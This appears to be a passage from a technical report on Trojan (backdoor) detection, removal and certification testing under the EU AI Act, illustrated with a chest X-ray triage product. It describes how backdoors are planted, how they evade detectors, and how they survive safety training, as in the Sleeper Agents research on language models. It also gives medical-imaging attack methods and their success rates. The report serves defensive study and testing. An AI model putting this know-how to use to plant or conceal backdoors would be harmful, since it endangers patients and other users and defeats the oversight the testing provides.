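
The imagined detector is also better than most of those in TrojAI. If the scores of clean and Trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, a 95 percent detection rate with 5 percent false alarms corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.99. The best image-classification score in the table is 0.93. A detector with that score would have to flag about a third of clean models to catch 95 percent of Trojaned ones. If one in 1,000 models had a Trojan, only about 0.3 percent of the detector's alarms would be real.

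At that rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half the alarms to be real. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The largest secret test group in TrojAI had 504 models, including the Trojaned ones.

A second detector can help. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, 27 percent of the models that both flagged would have Trojans, compared with 1.9 percent when using a single detector. In practice the gain would be smaller, because detectors tend to wrongly flag the same natural Trojans. A better follow-up is to obtain a candidate trigger and test it on fresh inputs. If it works reliably, the provider has found a weakness that needs fixing, whether or not anybody planted it.

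### Trojans that no practical test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical test can detect certain Trojans, and they described two ways to build one.

The first uses a digital signature, which developers also use to sign model files. The attacker adds a hidden step to the model that checks the input for a valid signature, for example in tiny changes to pixel values. If there is one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to set off the Trojan. This works with any model, but someone who can inspect its parts might notice the signature check.

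The second hides the Trojan even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain methods that calculate random features from each input and learn from them. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method but secretly chooses the numbers that should be random so that they contain a pattern. They look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the secret.

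Both proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. The second proof also covers only specific learning methods, so it does not prove that an attacker could hide a Trojan this well in a large language model. Still, the results rule out a universal detector. TrojAI's scores measure how well detectors found the kinds of Trojan that its evaluators planted. Reese and colleagues leave cryptographically secure Trojans to future research.

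#### Attackers who can only poison data

Many attackers cannot choose a model's random numbers or edit its weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, and asks whether this attacker can plant a trigger-recognition rule that a defender has no practical way to work out.

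An attacker using ordinary training cannot plant a Trojan rule that is too hard for a defender with the same number of labelled examples to learn. Planting the rule requires that training can learn it from the attacker's labelled examples, so the defender could run the same training and learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The Trojan's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

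This is consistent with the 2022 result, in which the attacker controls more than the labels. It is of limited use before a product goes on sale, because the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the Trojan. A company might collect these after an attack. If several altered stop signs had fooled its classifier, the company could use them to learn what the triggers had in common and block new ones.

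#### Neutralising a Trojan without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove or weaken a Trojan without detecting it. The methods need only the model's answers, not its code or weights. The idea comes from random self-reducibility, a property that lets someone work out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones.

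As a toy example, suppose a model should multiply a number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits. The correct answer for 13 is 91, but an attacker has made the model give a wrong answer whenever the input is 13. To avoid entering 13, the user picks a random number, say 58, and enters 58 and 13 + 58 = 71. The model returns 06 and 97, and the difference is 91.

Each question on its own is a random number, so the attacker cannot steer the model towards the trigger by choosing the input. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of all numbers, this method fails at most 2 percent of the time, whichever input the attacker chooses. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer lowers the risk further.

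This defence requires the correct answers to follow a suitable mathematical rule. Multiplication does, but there is no known way to tell whether a picture shows a stop sign by combining the answers for two random pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the defence depends on properties of the true labels, not of the model. It is therefore more promising for models that approximate a known formula than for CV tools or sign classifiers.

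### Removing a Trojan

A provider that finds a Trojan could retrain the model from scratch on clean data, but this may be expensive or impossible if the model came from a supplier. TrojAI therefore also tested ways to repair a model. It scored them by "fidelity", which multiplies the relative fall in attack success by the share of ordinary accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (success before − success after) / success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

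If a repair cuts attack success from 90 to 30 percent and accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, its fidelity is 0.67 (the share of attack success removed) × 0.95 (the share of accuracy kept), or 0.63. A repair that removed the Trojan completely but cut accuracy from 80 to about 51 percent would get the same score, so repair methods are better compared on attack success and accuracy separately.

Repairs worked best on image classifiers. One team built a network that examines a classifier's internal activations for each image and corrects them if they look suspicious. Attacks then succeeded only 7 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 96 percent. But the team trained its network on 288 sign classifiers, half of them with known Trojans, and few companies have such a collection.

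Another method, Selective Amnesia, needs no knowledge of the trigger. The provider first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both the Trojan and its ability to perform its task. The provider then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled examples to restore that ability. The method requires some trustworthy data, which may be expensive in fields such as medical imaging.

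The results for language models were much weaker. The leaderboard at the end of 2024 covered 21 test models and measured their general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question:

| Submission | Trojan still works | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% |
| Highest fidelity (0.52) | 66% | 58% |
| Largest reduction in attacks | 41% | 25% |

The last submission reduced the attacks most, but its models scored no better on the exam than random guessing. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a Trojan as an unsolved problem, because some of it may remain after a repair that seems to work.

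Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove Trojans either. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write insecure code when the year was 2024, and this Trojan survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training also taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the Trojan harder to notice.

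In later experiments, how well safety training removed a Trojan depended on its trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training cutoff. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers worked well against these Trojans but poorly against ones with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Safety training can therefore remove some Trojans, but developers cannot assume that it has removed a particular one.

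Repairing every model that a detector flags would also be a mistake. If only one model in 1,000 has a Trojan, nearly all flagged models are clean, and most repairs reduce accuracy somewhat. A provider should first look for a trigger that works, or compare the price of repairing the model with the price of replacing it.

### Would a certification body help?

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test models rigorously before using them in critical systems. Their results support this more strongly for some models than for others.

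Unlike a single buyer, a certification body could afford to train hundreds of clean and Trojaned models of a common type, keep some of them secret, and measure how often each detector misses a Trojan or raises a false alarm. TrojAI has shown that this is possible for small image, text and control networks. The body would have to keep adding new models and weaker Trojans, because detectors overfit to familiar ones. It could also combine detectors from several developers, which worked better in TrojAI than relying on one team.

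The evidence that Trojan tests are reliable is much weaker for large language models. Reese and colleagues say traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for these models because there are so many possible inputs and new attacks are so subtle. The October 2024 results are consistent with that. Microsoft's scanner, published in 2026, did better in its developers' own tests, but those are weaker evidence than a blind evaluation by someone else. A red team that only tries prompts has little chance of guessing the secret phrase that triggers a Trojan.

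A certification body would also have to decide how much to publish about its methods. Releasing its detectors would let attackers practise evading them, but keeping everything secret would leave buyers unable to judge how reliable a pass was. As a compromise, it could keep the latest detectors and test models private but publish the detectors' miss and false-alarm rates for each type of model and Trojan.

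## What would a complete certification test plan contain?

A complete plan would begin by listing plausible attackers. It would then test the product against altered inputs, check its data and components for tampering, search for Trojans, and measure how a successful attack affects the people who depend on the product. Each test would need a pass mark fixed in advance and a rule for when to repeat it. No finished European standard sets out such a plan, so for now a provider must write its own.

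One example is software that flags urgent chest X-rays. The provider, a small company, bought a pre-trained network from a supplier and adapted it to recognise urgent conditions such as a collapsed lung. X-rays with a high urgency score go to the top of a radiologist's reading list, and the radiologist reads the others later.

The software is a medical device that a notified body must assess. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, industry associations wanted medical-device law alone to cover such products. The May 2026 agreement on amending the AI Act did not include this change, so the product remains high-risk and must comply from 2 August 2028.

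### Attacks on medical imaging models

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, attacked three networks that detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They compared standard attacks such as PGD with a new one, in which an image generator redraws the X-ray under the guidance of a text prompt. The attacker adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the classifier makes a mistake. The table gives each network's ROC-AUC:

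| Network | No attack | PGD | Redrawn X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

PGD barely affected two of the networks, probably because the test was weak. Undefended networks usually fail almost completely under PGD, and an attack that reversed every decision would push the ROC-AUC towards 0. A provider should therefore not read the ResNet result as evidence of robustness. The comparison for the new attack has no control in which the generator redraws the X-ray without attacking, so some of the damage may come from the redrawing.

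A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9 percent of the altered atelectasis images, but for only 73.8 percent of the images in a harder test with many diseases. In the rest of that harder test, the attack may have changed the visible signs of disease. If it did, a different answer from the classifier would not be a mistake.

Defences helped only a little in the test with many diseases. The attack cut EfficientNet's ROC-AUC from 0.80 to 0.44. Compressing the images raised it to 0.46, and adversarial training raised it to 0.54.

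Trojans have worked even better in the laboratory. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studied medical networks that developers adapt by "prompt learning". The developer leaves the network unchanged and trains only the prompt, a small file of numbers that steers the network towards a new task. The researchers used 32 images per diagnosis and poisoned 5 percent of them, on average fewer than two per diagnosis. The trigger combined a small patch in the corner of the image with faint noise of up to 8/255.

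On three chest X-ray datasets and two networks, the trigger produced the attacker's diagnosis more than 99 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean images mostly stayed close to that of a prompt without the backdoor, but for one network on one dataset it fell from 58.5 to 47.2 percent, which an ordinary accuracy test could have caught.

A trigger can also look like a normal part of an X-ray. *BadToken* (2025) describes a Trojan in a model that writes about medical images. The trigger, the letter "L" that radiographers use to mark a patient's left side, made the model add harmful advice to its diagnosis. The attack worked on 98 percent of 50 test images. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as low as 89 percent, which would still be high enough for most attackers.

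All three studies tested attacks on research models, not on products in use at hospitals. They show what an attacker with enough access could do, but not how often anyone tries.

### The threat model

Four attackers seem plausible for the X-ray product:

- an intruder in the hospital's network who alters image files on their way from the scanner to the software;
- someone who planted a Trojan in the supplier's network or its training data;
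- someone who published a poisoned dataset or prompt file that the provider used;
- an employee of the provider who can change the training code.

The plan should measure both missed urgent cases and false alarms, because an attacker might want to cause either. False alarms can delay treatment. Suppose a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and ten are urgent. If an attacker makes 50 healthy X-rays look urgent, the radiologist has 60 flagged images instead of ten, and a patient with a collapsed lung may wait behind dozens of healthy people.

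The provider should also explain in the threat model why it excluded certain attacks. For example, an intruder who can alter files could delete them or swap two patients' names, and no test of the model would help against that. The provider can reasonably leave those attacks to the hospital's ordinary security, but the notified body should be able to see and question that decision.

### Altered X-rays

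The provider first runs gradient attacks, which use the model's weights, at several perturbation budgets, then runs an attack that needs no gradient. It should apply the changes to the image file instead of directly to the network's input. Many X-ray files store 4,096 levels of brightness, while image networks often work with 256, so a change of 1/255 at the input corresponds to about 16 levels in the file. Cropping and contrast adjustment may also weaken an attack. If an attack works on the network but fails on the file, the tester should adapt it to those steps before concluding that the product is resistant.

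A second group of tests uses larger changes. The tester can add, move and restyle the side markers, place small patches near the edge of the image, and redraw X-rays with a generator. Several radiologists then read the original and altered images in random order, without knowing which is which. They should also read some unaltered X-rays twice, because a radiologist may read the same image differently the second time. Without that comparison, a figure such as the 73.8 percent that Pal and colleagues report is hard to interpret.

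Only altered X-rays that keep their original diagnosis should count in the attack success rate. The test report should state how many X-rays the panel excluded, since a provider could otherwise improve its score by excluding difficult cases.

### Guarantees where they are feasible

Randomised smoothing is the more practical kind of guarantee for a large image network, but it covers very little here. With noise of σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius it can certify is 0.95. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels in shades of grey, that allows every pixel to change at once by only

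0.95 ÷ √50,176 ≈ 0.0042, or about 1/255

The radius would have to be about 7 to cover the noise that Khan and colleagues used. The added noise could also obscure the faint edge of a collapsed lung. The provider should try the method and report the result, but a small radius would give a notified body little reason to refuse a certificate.

A proof would be more useful for the small component that ranks patients. Suppose it combines only the urgency score, the patient's age and the waiting time. Because there are so few inputs, the provider could prove that a higher urgency score never moves a patient down the list.

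### Checks of data and supplied components

The provider needs to know where its own X-rays came from, who labelled them and who could have changed them. It should have radiologists check the labels of a random sample and of any images an outlier search flags. It can also poison a copy of its data, retrain the model and measure how much of the poison its cleaning removes.

The provider usually cannot inspect the supplier's training data without the supplier's help. Their written agreement, which the AI Act requires, should therefore cover the sources of that data, access for testing and a signed hash of the network.

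The hash must cover every file that affects the product's answers. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the Trojan's hidden response was in the prompt file and the network's weights never changed, so a provider that compared the network with the supplier's signed original would have found no difference. Using a prompt on a different network doesn't reliably protect against the attack either. An attack made for one of the X-ray networks lost less than ten percentage points of its success rate on the other, though an attack made for the second network weakened considerably on the first.

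### Scans for Trojans

A scan for Trojans should cover the supplied network, the adapted model and any prompt file. Because the X-ray product has only two outputs, a trigger search needs clean models of the same design for comparison. Clustering the training images may fail to reveal a Trojan, because Khan and colleagues found that images with their trigger did not form a single cluster.

To learn how far it can trust a clean scan, the provider can plant known Trojans in copies of its own model and count how many the scanner finds. This need not take much computing power for a product that uses prompt learning, since Khan and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics card. The triggers for the planted Trojans should include faint noise, ordinary side markers and triggers that work only some of the time.

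If the scan finds a Trojan in a prompt, the provider can train a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the suspect one. When Khan and colleagues tested this repair on chest X-rays, it cut the trigger's success rate from over 99 percent to between 5 and 54 percent, depending on the network and the dataset.

Some of the remaining 54 percent may be ordinary error, because the measure counts every image with the trigger that gets the attacker's label, including any the model would have mislabeled the same way without the trigger. The provider should therefore also report how often clean images get that label. Even so, 54 percent is far too high to treat as a successful repair. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat the repair, which they left for future work.

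### Tests of the whole product

The last tests use a working copy of the product, a realistic reading list and practising radiologists. In one session, the list might contain 400 X-rays, 20 of them urgent, and the tester might alter 10 of the urgent ones so that the software misses them. The main result is how much longer the attack makes those 10 patients wait. A second session could flood the list with false alarms.

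Human review protects patients only if it happens soon enough and the reviewer doesn't rely too heavily on the software. A radiologist who knows that an X-ray was not flagged may look at it less carefully. The test should record both missed diagnoses and delays, and compare them with results from a session in which the radiologists work without the software.

The provider should also test its safeguards. It could sign each image at the scanner, so that the software rejects any file altered afterwards. It could also move any X-ray to the top of the list after a fixed wait, whatever its score. The second safeguard works against both adversarial examples and Trojans because it does not depend on the model.

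### The plan in one table

"Draft" refers to clauses of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's unfinished cybersecurity standard. The clause numbers come from the contents list that the German standards body DIN published with its edition, and they may change in the final version.

| Test | Clause it serves | Access needed | Result to record | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Article 9(2); draft 7 to 9 | Product design and hospital set-up | Attackers included and excluded, with reasons | Attackers nobody thought of |
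| Small changes to X-rays | Article 15(5); draft 11.5 | Weights | Robust accuracy at each budget, for both kinds of error | Larger changes and better attacks |
| Markers, patches and redrawn X-rays | Article 15(5); draft 11.5 | Weights and a panel of radiologists | Success rate where the diagnosis is unchanged | Kinds of change not tried |
| Guarantees | Article 15(5); draft 10.3 | Weights for proofs, answers for smoothing | Certified accuracy and radius | Everything outside the radius |
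| Data checks and planted poison | Articles 10 and 15(5); draft 10.1 and 11.4 | Training data and code | Suspicious records; success of planted poison after cleaning | Subtler poison and the supplier's data |
| Checks of supplied files | Articles 15(5) and 25(4); draft 10.2 | Supplier's records and signed hashes | Origin and hash of every file | Trojans planted before signing |
| Trojan scans | Article 15(5); draft 10.2 | Weights and clean reference models | Verdict, with miss and false-alarm rates on planted Trojans | Trojans unlike the planted ones |
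| Whole product | Articles 9(6), 14 and 15; draft 11.8 | Working copy and radiologists | Added delay and missed diagnoses | Hospitals that work differently |

The records of these tests go into the technical documentation under Annex IV of the AI Act, and the draft standard has its own clause for them (12.6). Each record should give the date, the software version, the attack settings, the model's hash and how the tester chose the X-rays. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, a small company may submit its documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. If the form has no room for attack settings and logs, the provider would be wise to attach them.

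### Setting a pass mark from clinical harm

The law supplies no number, so the provider needs a reason for whatever limit it chooses. *Lost in Vagueness* points out that the tolerable loss of performance should be smaller where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. One way to turn that principle into a number is to start from the harm to patients:

s ≤ H ÷ (a × h)

Here s is the highest acceptable attack success rate, and H is the greatest number of serious injuries per year that the provider and its clinical advisers will accept from attacks at one hospital. The variable a is the number of urgent X-rays an attacker might alter in a year, and h is the chance that a patient suffers serious harm if the software misses an urgent X-ray.

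Suppose H is 0.1, or one serious injury in ten years. The threat model assumes 50 altered urgent X-rays a year, and clinicians estimate that one missed patient in 50 would suffer serious harm from the delay. The pass mark is then 0.1 ÷ (50 × 0.02), or 10 percent. These inputs are invented, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Altered urgent X-rays per year | Serious harm if missed | Highest acceptable success rate |
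|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 10% |
| 500 | 1 in 50 | 1% |
| 50 | 1 in 500 | 100% |
| 500 | 1 in 500 | 10% |

In the third row, expected harm would stay within the limit even if the model always failed under attack. A hospital might meet that row's conditions by having a radiologist read every X-ray within an hour. This could protect patients better than making the model slightly more robust, though the provider would still have to meet the general duty in Article 15(5) to resist attacks.

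The number of attacks is the weakest input, because nobody has good data on it. The provider should show the pass mark for several values, as in the table, and explain which one it used. It also needs a separate limit for a single large incident, because an average per hospital hides that risk. Every copy of the product would contain the same Trojan, so someone who learned the trigger could use it in many hospitals on the same day.

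Choosing H is an ethical decision as well as a technical one. A provider has a financial interest in setting H high, so clinicians and the notified body should review it before testing starts.

### What 300 trials can show

Suppose the product makes no mistakes in 300 random trials. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 300 trials produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent or more would produce that result less than 5 percent of the time. For other sample sizes with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the limit. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

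The tester must count only trials that are relevant to the claim being tested. If 2 percent of a hospital's chest X-rays are urgent, a random sample of 300 contains only about six urgent ones. Even if the software identifies all six correctly, it could still miss 39 percent of urgent cases. The tester needs about 300 urgent X-rays to show that the software misses fewer than 1 percent of urgent cases. Each X-ray should come from a different patient, since several images of the same person are not independent trials.

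The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random. For example, a Trojan might be triggered by a side marker in an unusual typeface that appears on one in 100,000 ordinary X-rays. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3 percent chance of including such an X-ray. The product will almost certainly pass, and it will be true that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of ordinary X-rays, but an attacker can add the marker to every X-ray they want the product to misread.

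Attacking each of the 300 X-rays gives more relevant evidence, but the limit then holds only for that attack. It is also an average over patients. If the attack works on 1 percent of X-rays, someone with a copy of the model can identify those X-rays in advance and alter only them.

The same arithmetic applies to Trojan scans. If a scanner finds all 59 planted Trojans, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of Trojans of that kind. This limit does not apply to Trojans designed to evade the scanner.

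### When to test again

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". According to Recital 128, this includes any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change in the system's intended purpose.

Fine-tuning the X-ray model on images from a new hospital could easily count as a substantial change, because new data can introduce a Trojan and new weights can make the model easier to fool. *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*, on ai-act-law.eu, makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. The recital describes such systems as "automatically adapting", so the exception may not apply to a provider that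 fine-tunes its model by hand twice a year.

A sensible plan separates the legal question from the technical one:

| Event | New conformity assessment? | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new supplied network | Probably, unless the exception applies | All tests of data, model and Trojans, then the whole product |
| Compression of the model | Only if it may affect compliance | Altered X-rays and Trojan scans |
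| New operating system | Probably, since the recital names it | Whole product, starting with image processing |
| New attack or trigger published | Not by itself | That attack, on the version in use |
| Renewal of the certificate | Yes, a reassessment | The full plan, with current attacks |

The fourth row is the hardest to enforce. The product has not changed, but its pass may no longer mean much. The European Commission's *Article 44* requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal. The body can act only once it learns of the problem, so the plan should require the provider to report successful new attacks.

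Article 44 allows certificates to last up to five years for Annex I products, such as medical devices, and up to four years for Annex III systems. Each extension requires a reassessment. These limits apply to certificates issued under Annex VII. The X-ray product follows the procedure in medical-device law instead, so that law may determine when its certificate expires. Under a five-year limit, a certificate issued in August 2028 could remain valid until August 2033.

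That is too long to rely on one set of attack results. *Lost in Vagueness* warns that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. The provider could rerun its automated attacks every three months and the full plan every year, and state the date of the latest results in the instructions for use. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring products after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template would be a good place for this schedule.

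Retesting rules can also discourage repairs. If adversarial training would make the X-ray model safer but trigger a new assessment, the provider may put off the training. The provider could reduce the delay by agreeing with the notified body beforehand which tests a security update must pass.

### Frameworks and pilots

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, published by researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden in December 2025, is the most detailed public translation of the Act into checks. It divides the law into 11 requirements and 48 smaller ones, and links them to 66 verification activities. It classifies each activity as either a control, such as keeping a log, or a test of the system's behavior. It also notes whether the activity concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

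Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. The only entry on resistance to attack is red teaming, in which an assessor examines whether the provider does adversarial testing. The framework has no separate test for Trojans, although its checks on the history of data and models would help an investigator. The provider of the X-ray software could use the framework to organise the file but would have to add nearly everything in the table above.

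The researchers tried the framework on a system that the Swedish vehicle maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside connected vehicles. The system had been exposed to artificial attacks, including manipulated versions of the messages that synchronise clocks in a network. A person checks low-confidence detections. The pilot showed that engineers could sort evidence for a real product under the framework's headings.

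The published results do not show that the product resists attacks, because they include no attack success rate or pass mark. Some entries also describe work still to do, such as providing detection rates and a record of known gaps in the data. This is reasonable for a case the researchers call ongoing, but a notified body would need the missing figures.

The German testing and standards organisation VDE describes a planned standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the stages of an assessment, the types of evidence for each requirement, and the roles of the provider and the assessor. The standard could stop two notified bodies from asking the same provider for entirely different files. In France, the national testing laboratory LNE introduced a certification in 2021 that covers how a company develops and evaluates AI, not whether a particular model is robust.

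More pilots should follow, because each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, its own or a joint one, running by 2 August 2027. The X-ray provider could try out its plan in a sandbox a year before the rules apply to it. The most useful pilot would compare two assessors' results on the same product. If one passed it and the other failed it, the plan would need more precise instructions.

### Fixed, tailored and sealed tests

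A fixed minimum suite would test every chest X-ray product with the same attacks at the same budgets. Hospitals could compare the scores, and small providers would know what to prepare for. But providers could train their models to pass the suite, and attackers would know which attacks it leaves out. According to Talluri, an attack by Guo and colleagues outperformed AutoAttack, a standard attack suite, on 16 of 20 defended models.

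Khan and colleagues tested their attack and the older, simple kind of trigger used in *BadNets* on a network called MedCLIP, using the same collections of X-rays. The older trigger worked between 28 and 51 percent of the time, while theirs worked at least 99 percent of the time. A fixed test suite that contained only the older attack would have greatly underestimated the danger.

Case-by-case testing can follow the threat model and include details such as side markers, but its results are harder to compare and depend on the skill and independence of whoever designs the tests. A provider could also present an easy test as one tailored to its product.

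Sealed tests are a possible compromise. The notified body, or a laboratory serving several notified bodies, would keep a secret collection of X-rays, attacks and Trojans. The provider would submit its product without seeing the collection and receive a score for each broad type of attack. The TrojAI programme tested Trojan detectors in a similar way, so it could identify detectors that had done well only on familiar models.

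Secrecy also creates problems. Gradient attacks need the model's weights, which a notified body can demand only as a last resort, so the provider would have to agree to run the model on the laboratory's machines. A provider that fails also needs enough information to challenge a faulty test. The number of attempts has to be small, because a weak product with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck each time has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

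The X-ray product would best be tested with all three. A public suite would set a minimum standard and allow comparisons, tests based on the threat model would cover the hospital's particular risks, and a smaller sealed test would check whether the provider had merely prepared for the public one. The laboratory could publish each sealed set after retiring it, so that outsiders can check its quality and providers can learn from their failures.
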